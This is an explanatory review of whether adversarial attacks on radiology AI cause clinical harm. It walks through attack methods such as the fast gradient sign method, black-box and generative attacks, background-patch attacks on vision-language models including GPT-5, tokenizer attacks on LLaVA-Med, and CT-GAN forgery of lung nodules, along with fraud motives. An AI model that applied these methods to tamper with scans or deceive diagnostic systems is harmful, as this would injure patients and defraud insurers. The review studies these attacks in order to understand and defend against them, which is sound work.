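# Whether accuracy drops under adversarial attack predict clinical harm in AI-assisted radiology

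## How AI reads scans, how it is attacked, and what counts as harm

Radiology departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help interpret X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and MRI scans. The usual tool is a neural network, a program trained on many labelled scans to score how likely a new scan is to show, for example, a chest tumour. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters a scan, often too slightly for a person to see, to make the network's output wrong. Such attacks can reduce a good network's accuracy to nearly zero on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test scans with known answers.

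It is unsettled whether the collapse in accuracy under attack would mean harm to patients. Benchmarks involve no patients who could be injured and usually no radiologist, while hospitals have both, along with earlier scans, colleagues and follow-up tests that might catch an error. Whether the collapse predicts missed cancers or matters only in the laboratory depends a good deal on how the hospital uses the software.

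### Four jobs for the software

The most limited job given to AI is sorting the worklist. The PACS, the hospital system that stores and distributes scans, passes each new image to the software, which moves suspected emergencies to the top of the radiologists' queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this class of product as software that prioritises scans and notifies clinicians, but gives them no other information from its analysis. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes one such queue in live use, where a commercial tool checked chest X-rays for ten findings, including a collapsed lung, before eight radiologists reported on them. If the software wrongly gives a scan low priority, somebody still reads it, but perhaps hours later than they should have.

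Software can also advise the radiologist during the reading. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening software, distinguishes two generations of these tools. Detection aids, on sale since the early 2000s, mark a region to look at without judging it, and they produced too many false alarms. Diagnosis aids, which came with modern neural networks, also rate how suspicious the region is. Tools also differ in when the radiologist sees the marks. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing detection aids, distinguishes concurrent reading, where the marks are available throughout, from a design in which the radiologist sees them only after reading the scan alone. Some software goes further and drafts the report, so the radiologist starts from finished sentences. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology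 Reports* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA gave a Breakthrough designation to one such product, Aidoc's First Read for chest X-rays. The designation speeds up review but does not authorize sale.

The FDA guidance calls the read-alone-first design "second reader" use, but in European breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, the phrase refers to software replacing one of them. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluated a version in which the software's result counts as the second reading if it matches the first radiologist's decision. If it does not, a second radiologist reads the scan. In modelling for the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a workflow of this type cut the reading workload by 44% and missed one cancer that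 routine double reading had found. In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* compares, an AI second reader typically halved the number of initial readings, but the change in the number of cases going to arbitration ranged from a 21% decrease to a 305% increase.

Finally, software can report a scan without a radiologist. In September 2026 Vara obtained a CE mark, the certification that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms by itself. All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist, and the certificate does not cover women with symptoms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the large German study behind the product did not test the software reporting mammograms alone. Radiologists in that study chose when to use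 AI support, and the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. Adoption depends on national screening guidelines, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch "tomorrow".

Vara's certificate is a first only for breast imaging. In 2022, the EU cleared ChestLink, an Oxipit tool that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, as the news story *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported. The FDA authorised an autonomous reader of retinal images in 2018.

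Most hospital use of AI today is advisory. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, 75% of UK departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier, while 58% used it to pick out features on scans and 11% used it to draft reports (*AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*). By July 2026 about one in three chest X-rays in England had AI support, according to Civil Service World's *Healing "pilotitis"* (2026), which draws on an interview with an NHS England official. The national total is over 7 million chest X-rays a year, according to the government's announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, so a third would be well over 2 million. The government calls the tools a "second pair of eyes" and promises them to every NHS trust (the bodies that run England's public hospitals) by 2029. In the United States, the FDA had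 authorised 1,524 AI devices by March 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026), but the number of authorised products is a poor guide to how many hospitals use them.

### Measuring how often the software is right

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy. Neither depends directly on how common the disease is, so both can mislead. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. It found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%, then calculated what these figures would mean for 10,000 patients at three levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have an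 abnormality.

| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 0.2% | Prevalence 45% | Prevalence 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, output "abnormal" (true positive) | 20 | 4,401 | 8,313 |
| Abnormal, output "normal" (false negative) | 0 | 99 | 187 |
| Normal, output "normal" (true negative) | 9,461 | 5,214 | 1,422 |
| Normal, output "abnormal" (false positive) | 519 | 286 | 78 |

At the lowest prevalence, 519 of the 539 alarms are false. At the highest, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is false, but about one in nine scans labeled "normal" is abnormal. The software's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. Disease is far more common in many test sets than in screening clinics, and the FDA guidance warns that this enrichment will probably also change how human readers perform.

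The pooled figures are uncertain. Individual studies in the review had specificities from 28% to 100%, and Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low, although they also conclude that the technology is ready for use. The only large study under real working conditions is by the review's lead author. It reported no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, which is fewer than one would expect from any screening test, so other researchers should repeat it.

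Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the software labels a scan abnormal. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Researchers can compare systems without fixing a threshold by using the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Under attack the AUC can fall well below 0.5, because the attacker lowers the scores of diseased scans and raises those of healthy ones. A hospital, however, runs its software at one threshold, so an attack matters there only if it moves a scan's score across that threshold. If a scan with a tumour scores just above the threshold, a very small drop in score is enough for the software to label it normal.

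### How an attack works

The standard textbook example is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original scan, as a list of pixel brightnesses, and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Developers use nearly the same calculation to train a network, but they adjust the network to reduce the loss, while an attacker adjusts the image to increase it.

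The sign function then discards the size of each pixel's effect and keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε, the perturbation size, sets the largest change to any pixel as a fraction of the full brightness range. In an image with 256 grey levels, an ε of 0.004 is about one level. Every pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker by one barely visible level, and all these changes push the output towards the wrong answer.

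Such a small change can matter mainly because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose the image has n pixels and the loss is equally sensitive to each, with sensitivity g. If the network is roughly linear over so short a distance, an attack that changes every pixel by ε raises the loss by about ε·g·n. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the loss by only ε·g·√n, because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel. Many classifiers take images 224 pixels square, so n is 50,176 and the attack shifts the loss about 224 times as much as noise that looks much the same to a person. This is also a reason not to assume that a network which fails under attack will fail on an ordinary grainy X-ray.

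A real network's output does not change linearly with its input, so one big step often overshoots. Iterative attacks take many small steps instead, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε. They usually do more damage than a single step. In a universal attack, the attacker looks for a single pattern that spoils the output on most images, to avoid computing a new one for each patient. Generative attacks train a second network to produce the alteration, which may be faint noise or a realistic change to the anatomy, such as an added or removed tumour.

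The discussion so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internal workings and can compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and must work from the model's outputs, or develop the alteration on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge and goal, by timing, and by whether the computation runs once or many times. Timing matters because an attacker can corrupt the training data long before a patient is scanned, or alter the scan on its way to the software.

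### From a wrong output to an injured patient

Dietrich and colleagues are right to call patient harm a "potential" consequence of attacks. Papers on the subject often fail to distinguish between three events that need separate names.

A *wrong output* is an error by the software, such as a low score for a scan that shows a collapsed lung. If the radiologist sees the collapsed lung anyway and reports it, the final report is still correct. A *diagnostic error* is a wrong, missed or late diagnosis in the final report, whatever the cause. Many happen without an attacker or AI. In a Danish study that Vasilev and colleagues include, radiologists caught 72.3% of abnormal chest X-rays in their routine reports. *Clinical harm* is injury that follows from a diagnostic error, such as delayed treatment or an unnecessary biopsy. A report that misses a small, harmless nodule contains an error, but that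 error may never harm the patient.

Even the first of these events, a miss by the software, is uncertain. The review by Vasilev and colleagues used radiologists' reports as its reference standard, so a "miss" there means the software disagreed with a radiologist, who may have been wrong. There is also almost no evidence on what happens to patients, even when AI is in ordinary use and nobody has altered the scans. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviewed 21 studies, of which 18 were retrospective and one was a randomised trial, and none measured patient outcomes.

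A chain of five events joins the altered scan to the injury:

- D: a damaging image, one that could upset the software, reaches the AI.
- O: the output changes from right to wrong.
- F: the radiologist follows the wrong output.
- M: every later check misses the mistake.
- I: the patient suffers an injury as a result.

The probability that a given scan leads to harm by this route is the product

P(harm) = P(D) × P(O | D) × P(F | D, O) × P(M | D, O, F) × P(I | D, O, F, M)

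where the bar means "given that". P(F | D, O), for example, is the probability that the radiologist goes along with the software given that a damaging image arrived and the output was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence, acts on this link. Because the terms multiply, one very small link makes the whole product small, however bad the others are.

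These terms depend on how the software is used. When it reports alone, P(F | D, O) is 1 because there is no radiologist to disagree. When it only sorts the worklist, "following" means reading the scan in the order the software gave it, and any injury comes from delay. When it replaces the second reader of a mammogram, a wrong "normal" stands only if the first radiologist also called the scan normal.

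The formula is exact if each term is conditional on the ones before it, but nobody has measured the terms that way. Multiplying averages from separate studies could therefore give a result that is too high or too low. If attacks succeed most easily on faint, ambiguous tumours, where radiologists also rely most on the software, the true product would be larger than the averages suggest. It would be smaller if attacks succeed just as well on large, obvious tumours that no radiologist would overlook. The radiologist might also have missed the tumour without AI, in which case the attack did not cause the injury, so a fair estimate has to subtract the errors that would have happened anyway.

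A benchmark of accuracy under attack measures only P(O | D). The experimenters supply the damaging images themselves, which fixes P(D) at 1, and they stop at the output, before F, M or I can happen. The result applies only to the attack, ε and threshold they chose. It also needs to be compared with accuracy on the unaltered scans, because the model gets some of the same scans wrong without an attack.

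## The view that a large drop in accuracy warns of patient harm

Many researchers accept that a benchmark measures only the software's output, but still regard a large drop in accuracy as a warning about patients. They argue that attacks require few resources, are invisible to people, and work on every standard type of model. Billions of dollars depend on the output of medical software, so someone will eventually have a reason to use an attack. Hospitals replace software slowly, so a weakness they install today may remain for years. These researchers conclude that no one should wait for a patient to be injured before fixing it, especially since a faint change to an ambiguous scan might never be discovered.

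*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023) states this view most starkly. It reports that changing a single pixel can flip the diagnosis on nearly every type of medical image and that, in the worst case, patients would die. Samuel Finlayson, then a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, and several co-authors made an earlier and more careful case that relies as much on financial arguments as on computer science.

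### The 2018 experiments

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) describes three classifiers modelled on well-known published ones. One detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, one detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. The team built all three by training ResNet-50, a general-purpose image network, further on medical images.

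Their main attack altered each image in 20 small steps and changed no pixel by more than ε = 0.02. For the black-box version, they calculated the changes on a second network with the same architecture but separate training, then ran the altered images through the first. They also tested a universal attack, a conspicuous patch pasted onto the image. As a control, they pasted on an ordinary medical image from the opposite class.

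| Images classified correctly | Chest X-ray | Retina | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| White-box, invisible change | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box, invisible change | 15.1% | 0.01% | 37.9% |
| Black-box, visible patch | 9.7% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary image as patch (control) | 92.1% | 78.5% | 67.5% |

The white-box attack left the chest X-ray model with no correct answers and an average confidence of 100% in its wrong ones. Accuracy fell below chance because the team pushed every output away from the right answer. A real attacker would usually want to change results in only one direction, such as from sick to healthy, but the team changed them in both.

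The 15.1% figure is harder to dismiss because that attack didn't need a copy of the hospital's software, which an outsider would rarely have. It used a substitute with exactly the same architecture, which is a generous assumption. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all the most successful published systems adapted one of a few public networks, so an attacker could make a good guess at the architecture.

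In the control result for chest X-rays, accuracy hardly fell, but the AUC dropped from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to chance. Presumably most of the test X-rays were normal, so a model that classified nearly all of them as normal would still have had high accuracy.

Other teams' results vary more. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (2022) lists earlier attacks that lowered accuracy by anywhere from 2–3% to 100%. For COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans, accuracy fell by up to 90% with one network and up to 63% with another. A one-pixel attack on lung-screening scans lowered accuracy the least, which is hard to reconcile with other researchers' claims for such attacks. On mammograms, accuracy fell by up to 30%, but an index of similarity between the original and altered images fell below 0.2, where 1 means identical. Attacks that lower accuracy are often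 invisible, but at that strength anyone could probably have seen that something was wrong.

### Who would profit

A year after the preprint, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues set out the motives for an attack in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), starting with billing. American doctors and insurers already work against each other over which diagnosis codes earn a payment, and some doctors routinely "upcode", or bill for something more expensive than what they did. In a milder form of this, the Endocrine Society's website recommended that doctors treating obese patients leave out the code for metabolic syndrome, which insurers would probably refuse, and bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome. Each code is true, but the doctor has still chosen the input to get a particular answer. Finlayson and colleagues argue that if software makes the decision,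 this is already a crude adversarial attack.

The 2018 preprint predicts that fraud will extend to images. Suppose an insurer pays for a mole's removal only if a classifier labels it a melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. The insurer could then check whose image it is, which the preprint describes as feasible because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An invisible alteration to the right patient's picture would pass that check. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway, a human auditor could hardly prove fraud. The preprint mentions a Florida dermatologist who might have used such a method and who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

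The preprint's radiology example is a positive chest X-ray, which often justifies a CT scan, a biopsy or surgery, all of which pay better. Insurers could also cheat by altering mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify for an operation the insurer has to cover.

The other scenario is a rigged drug trial. Researchers often measure how well a cancer drug works by the amount of tumour visible on chest CT. If regulators required software to do the measuring, a company could alter the scans taken after treatment to get the result it wanted, and the scans would look normal even if the company published them. The company would have a considerable financial incentive, since the preprint gives an estimate of $1.67 billion for the median revenue of a new cancer drug four years after approval.

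When the *Science* article appeared, these were guesses about the future. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson, the article's lead author, reports finding no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software for approvals. That has partly changed. In *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing* (2023), the US insurer Anthem told brokers that software would help check dental X-rays against each plan's rules, under human oversight. Life Insurance International reports that software from the dental AI company Overjet now approves some claims automatically. The FDA (2025) has qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. So attackers now have roughly the kind of targets Finlayson predicted, although people still take part in the decision in two of the three cases.

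Matthew Lungren, a radiologist then at Stanford, was not persuaded, saying in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that "there are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system." Finlayson's *FAQ* partly answers this objection by suggesting that doctors who would never submit a fake image might be comfortable rotating a real one slightly or choosing the most favourable of several. For some models, a small rotation is enough to change the output.

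I think the larger difficulty lies in whose software these people would attack.

Attackers stand to make money by deceiving the insurer or the regulator, whose systems are separate from the one that advises the radiologist. In the mole example, the surgeon is already dishonest, and the attack only removes a check. The patient may have an unnecessary operation, but no doctor has followed a wrong output. In the trial example, the attack harms later patients, who take a drug that does not work. These injuries would be real, but the accuracy of a hospital's chest X-ray model under attack is little help in estimating how many there would be. Finlayson told Axios that "there's way more effective ways to kill a person" than attacking a diagnosis, and the *FAQ* compares attacks meant to hurt someone to hacking pacemakers, which has been possible for years but which few people seem motivated to do.

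### Acting before there is a victim

In their *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, and they ask whether to act anyway. The case for acting early is that medical software is hard to change. As late as 2013, most American hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding system from 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990. But they warn that early rules could lock in a focus on the wrong threats, and that holding back every vulnerable product might do more harm than good. They prefer modest steps, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured so that investigators can later check for tampering.

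This warning is milder than the work's reputation might suggest. The first version of the preprint urged "caution in deploying deep-learning systems in clinical settings", as quoted in Ridley's *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?* The revised version calls for practitioners to be aware of the vulnerabilities when they deploy such systems. In the *FAQ*, Finlayson answers "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, and puts problems such as changes in the patient population first. The team's concern was that senior people at hospitals and insurers had generally never heard of adversarial examples.

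The *FAQ* also argues that this vulnerability matters even when there is no attacker. If an invisible change can reverse a diagnosis, the network has not learned to ignore things that any doctor would ignore, which is a reason to distrust it in safety-critical work generally. This is a good argument for studying attacks, but it does not show how often the network will fail in practice. The *Science* article stresses that the harmful pattern has a near-zero probability of arising by chance.

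### A chest X-ray model in 2026

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, link accuracy drops to patient harm more directly. They focus on primary health centres in Nigeria, where community health workers use decision-support software and specialists are scarce. Somebody could be much more likely to follow a wrong output there than in a radiology department, which makes the harm view more plausible in this setting.

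Gabriel and Yusuf took DenseNet121, the network behind the chest X-ray classifier CheXNet, and trained it further on 600 X-rays: 200 from patients with COVID-19, 200 from patients with other pneumonia and 200 normal ones. They used less than 1% of the 85,318 images in their source collection. The model classified all its training images correctly by the fifth of ten rounds, and they list overfitting, or memorising particular examples, as a possible limitation. They tested the model on 150 other X-rays, 50 per class, using a white-box, single-step attack at increasing strengths.

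| ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 89.3% |
| 0.021 | 62.0% |
| 0.043 | 64.0% |
| 0.086 | 54.0% |
| 0.150 | 43.3% |
| 0.300 | 34.7% |

Random guessing among three classes would give 33.3% accuracy. The measured accuracies are rough because the test used only 150 images. The 95% confidence interval for the 62.0% runs from 54.2% to 69.8%. The paper gives no interval for the baseline, but the usual formula gives about 83% to 93%. The drop is still much too large to be chance. A determined attacker might lower accuracy further, since this attack took only a single step.

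Gabriel and Yusuf tried three defences at ε = 0.021. Slightly blurring the altered X-rays lowered accuracy to 34.7%, from 61.3% without a defence in this part of the experiment (one image fewer than the 62.0% above). A majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each X-ray raised accuracy to 72.7%. The third defence was extra training on altered images, for only five steps. Gabriel and Yusuf write that all three defences failed, but they give no accuracy for the third.

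The blurring result is odd. The paper reports no test of the same blur on unaltered X-rays, so the blur itself may have ruined the images. With the third result also missing, the evidence only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the vulnerability is "architecturally embedded".

It is also unclear how strong the attack was. Gabriel and Yusuf describe ε = 0.021 as 2.1% of the intensity range, or about five of 256 grey levels. But they also normalised the images, which means subtracting an average brightness from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225, and they do not state whether ε applies before or after this step. If it applies after, the change on the original scale is

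0.021 × 0.225 ≈ 0.005

or 0.5% of the range, little more than one grey level. The attack would then be about a quarter as strong as the paper indicates, and the model correspondingly more fragile. Their further claim, that ordinary image faults are as large as the attack, depends on the same missing detail.

The paper's clinical language is less well supported than its measurements. The paper labels 62.0% accuracy the "clinical danger zone" in one table, but starts the danger zone below 50% in a chart of the defences. Neither boundary comes from clinical data. No clinician used the outputs, and no patient received treatment because of them. The overall accuracy figure also doesn't show the large differences between the three classes.

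### Models that describe the scan

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than DenseNet121, which dates from 2017. It covered six vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The black-box attack, MedFocusLeak, was developed on openly available models. It alters patches of the background, leaving the diseased area unchanged, to draw the model's attention away from the disease.

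On chest X-rays, the attack scored 0.46 against GPT-5 and 0.43 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the best rival attacks scored 0.37 and 0.36. Another language model assigned these scores based on how far the target's answer moved from its answer for the unaltered image. They are not error rates, because that first answer could itself have been wrong.

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior medical expert, also compared the model's answers before and after the alteration, using 30 cases per attack for each type of scan. They gave the MedFocusLeak answers an average of 3.94 on a five-point scale, where 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. In one of the paper's examples, a brain MRI report that had described a possible tumour became a report of a normal brain.

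This experiment comes closest of these to a clinical judgement, but the interns rated how dangerous the text would be if somebody believed it. They did not have to diagnose a patient with its help, and they had the original answer for comparison. They also gave the altered images an average quality score of 3.5, where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means indistinguishable from the original. This score is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ghosh and colleagues that the changes are imperceptible and can deceive human experts.

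Loughzali, Reki and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, studied tokenizers, which some newer systems use to turn an image into a sequence of codes that another model reads. Many tokenizers are public, and a weakness in one could affect every system that uses it. The team tested four on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. Unlike Gabriel and Yusuf, they state their scale, and their standard attack changes each pixel by at most one grey level.

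The damage depended on how the rest of the system used the codes. When a system turned the codes back into an image and classified that image, an attack that used the correct diagnosis and the classifier's gradients cut the AUC to 0.013 or less with all four tokenizers. Classifiers that read the codes directly were much less affected, with an average AUC of at least 0.74. A second attack, which needed only the public tokenizer, barely affected the reconstructed images, but it cut the AUC for direct reading from 0.919 to 0.239 with a tokenizer called MedITok. MedITok was the only one of the four trained on medical images, and it was the most accurate before the attack.

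The team then tried the second attack, at a strength of about four grey levels, on LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model that receives its images through MedITok. Only 1% of its answers remained correct, while random noise of the same size did not lower accuracy. The model reported advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant skin lesion benign. The chest X-ray example is less alarming because any radiologist would notice the mistake: the model misidentified the chest as an abdomen and described the liver. This part of the study used only 20 images of each type.

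None of the six defences protected both ways of using the codes. Adding random noise to the image raised MedITok's AUC for direct reading from 0.104 to 0.828 under a stronger attack, but barely helped two of the other tokenizers. Several defences stopped working once the attacker accounted for them.

The weakness found in 2018 is therefore not limited to old networks. Researchers can still change the output of medical AI with very small alterations, sometimes without access to the model. Concluding that patients will be injured requires assuming that somebody acts on the output, which none of these experiments tested. The assumption is reasonable for software that issues reports without human review, or for a clinic with no specialist. It is less secure in a radiology department, because an alteration too faint for a person to see leaves the tumour visible to the radiologist.

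## The view that radiologists stop most of the harm

If an attack is too faint to see, a trained reader can still find the tumour and tell that the software is wrong to call the scan normal. People who expect attacks to do little harm mainly rely on this. They accept that an attack will often produce a wrong output (O in the chain from altered scan to injury), but they expect few radiologists to follow it (F) and later checks to catch many of the remaining mistakes (M).

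Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make this case in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, before testing an attack designed to get round it. They write that a patch stuck onto the image is often obvious. Faint noise may be "easy for a domain expert to catch" because the wrong output does not match the anatomy on the screen. If an attacker replaces the whole scan with a fake, the radiologist can compare it with the patient's notes and earlier scans. For example, if a woman's last three mammograms showed the same harmless cyst, the radiologist could notice that the fake shows different breasts.

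The harm from an invisible attack is also limited if radiologists ignore the software and read scans as carefully as before, because patients then get the same care as in a hospital without AI. In the large German mammography study of Vara's product, AI support was associated with about one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. If an attacker spoiled every output and the radiologists ignored them all, the programme would find roughly one fewer cancer per 1,000 women. This is only a rough estimate because the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

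The argument is weaker for faint tumours, because nothing prompts a second look when the software misses one. False alarms are easier to deal with because the radiologist can check the marked spot and see healthy tissue. Zhou and colleagues did not test their remark about noise, which they offered as a reason to study something harder.

### A clinician reads the altered X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test. Its white-box attack alters the X-ray with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, rather than by adding noise. The generator partly scrambles the image and then rebuilds it, guided by a short text prompt. The attack adjusts how the generator processes the prompt until a classifier fails on the rebuilt X-ray.

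The team attacked three networks on two tasks: detecting atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, and detecting 15 chest diseases at once. The table gives the AUROC, another name for the AUC.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, unaltered | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Atelectasis, attacked | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Multi-disease, unaltered | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
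| Multi-disease, attacked | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

In the atelectasis task, the attack pushed the performance of DenseNet and EfficientNet below chance, but the clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images. In the multi-disease task, it stayed the same for 73.8%. The first figure is what we would expect if radiologists stop most of the harm, since the attack badly damaged the software's performance but hardly affected the clinician's.

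This is limited evidence, however. Pal and colleagues refer to "the clinician" in the singular, don't state how many images this person read, and ask for a larger study with several radiologists. The 73.8% appears only in their abstract. They also don't describe showing the clinician the classifier's wrong answer, so the exercise measured whether the X-ray still looked the same to a doctor, but not whether the doctor would have kept to that reading when a computer disagreed.

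The multi-disease figure raises a different problem, which is that some of the classifier's measured errors may be correct readings of the altered X-ray. In about a quarter of these cases, the clinician read the altered X-ray differently from the original, so the attack may have changed the visible evidence of disease. Pal and colleagues counted a multi-disease attack as successful if the classifier missed every disease on the original label. If the generator had faded the fluid around a lung until it was no longer visible, a classifier that found no fluid would be right about the altered image and wrong only by the original label.

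Some of the changed readings may also have nothing to do with the attack, because radiologists sometimes read the same X-ray differently the second time. The paper doesn't report having the clinician reread unaltered X-rays, which would have shown how often this happens. It also doesn't report a control in which the generator rebuilt X-rays without trying to fool the classifier, which would have helped show whether the rebuilding alone changed some of the readings.

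Pal and colleagues also tested defences against their own attack. Smoothing or compressing the images raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.46 at most. Retraining the software on a large share of altered images raised it to 0.54, which is still close to guessing. They recommend keeping a person in the loop, and with defences this weak it is hard to see what else a hospital could rely on if it received an attacked image.

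### Attacks that change the anatomy

The main objection to relying on radiologists is that an attacker can alter the anatomy shown in an image. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, along with two generative networks. One inserted cancerous tissue into images without cancer, and the other removed it from images with cancer.

Before the attack, the classifier correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. Of the 363 images it had classified correctly, the altered versions fooled it on 251, or 69.1%. It missed 42 of the 44 cancers that the network had hidden and raised a false alarm on 209 of the 319 cancer-free images.

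This failure differs from the one that noise causes. Zhou and colleagues also scored the classifier on how well it recognised what each altered image was supposed to look like. By that standard its AUC was 0.94, against 0.82 on real mammograms, so it separated the forged cancers from the forged healthy breasts better than it separated the real ones. The classifier mostly identified what the altered images showed, but the images misrepresented the patients, so a radiologist who trusted them would make the same mistake. A benchmark records a drop in accuracy in both cases, although a radiologist is far more likely to prevent harm after a noise attack.

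A radiologist might still notice that an image had been altered. To test this, Zhou and colleagues showed five breast-imaging specialists 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and asked them to mark each one as real, not real or unsure. The specialists then studied 100 examples of a real image beside its altered version, with the difference between the two shown separately, before judging 440 new images.

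| Years in breast imaging | Fakes spotted, before training | Fakes spotted, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the five readers spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and the most experienced reader spotted the fewest. Their average accuracy across all images was 64% both before and after training. Two readers caught more fakes afterwards, though one did so only by also rejecting more real mammograms, and the newest reader got much worse. The results in the table give little reason to share Zhou and colleagues' view that the training is promising.

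Suspicion also led some readers to reject too many real mammograms for a breast clinic to function. In an earlier round, every image was real but the readers did not know this, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% of the mammograms as real.

None of the five radiologists made a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many cancers they would have missed. They also judged single images at reduced resolution. Zhou and colleagues describe no patient history or earlier mammograms accompanying the images, though in their introduction they expect checks against these to expose a fake.

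### What radiologists diagnose from a forged scan

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) did ask for diagnoses in *CT-GAN*. They built software that replaces a small cube of a chest CT scan with generated tissue matching the lung around it. The software uses one network trained on large nodules, which may be cancers, to add such nodules, and another trained on tiny harmless nodules to remove large ones. The team also intercepted scans in a working hospital, with the hospital's permission.

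Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The counts below are the paper's results by patient, summed across the three radiologists.

| Scans | Readings | Wrong about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 90 | 89 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 90 | 81 |
| 10 unaltered, no cancer | 30 | 0 |
| 10 unaltered, with cancer | 30 | 1 |

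On the unaltered scans the radiologists made one error in 60 readings, so their skill was not the problem. They agreed that a third of the added cancers needed surgery or a biopsy at once and that all of them needed follow-up. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a nodule. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher error rate for removals, 94%, than the 90% in these counts.)

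Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The paper gives two sets of error rates for this round. Its introduction has 60% for added cancers and 87% for removed ones, while its results section has 70% and 90%. The likeliest explanation is that the second set includes the screening AI that the team also tested. The paper describes that AI as completely fooled, and counting it as a fourth reader gives

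(3 × 60% + 100%) ÷ 4 = 70%

and, in the same way, 90% for removals. If so, the radiologists alone were wrong in 9 of 15 readings of added cancers and 13 of 15 readings of removed ones. These are small numbers, but the warning seems to have helped a good deal with added cancers and very little with removed ones. That makes some sense, since a reader can examine a suspicious nodule closely but has nothing to examine where a nodule used to be.

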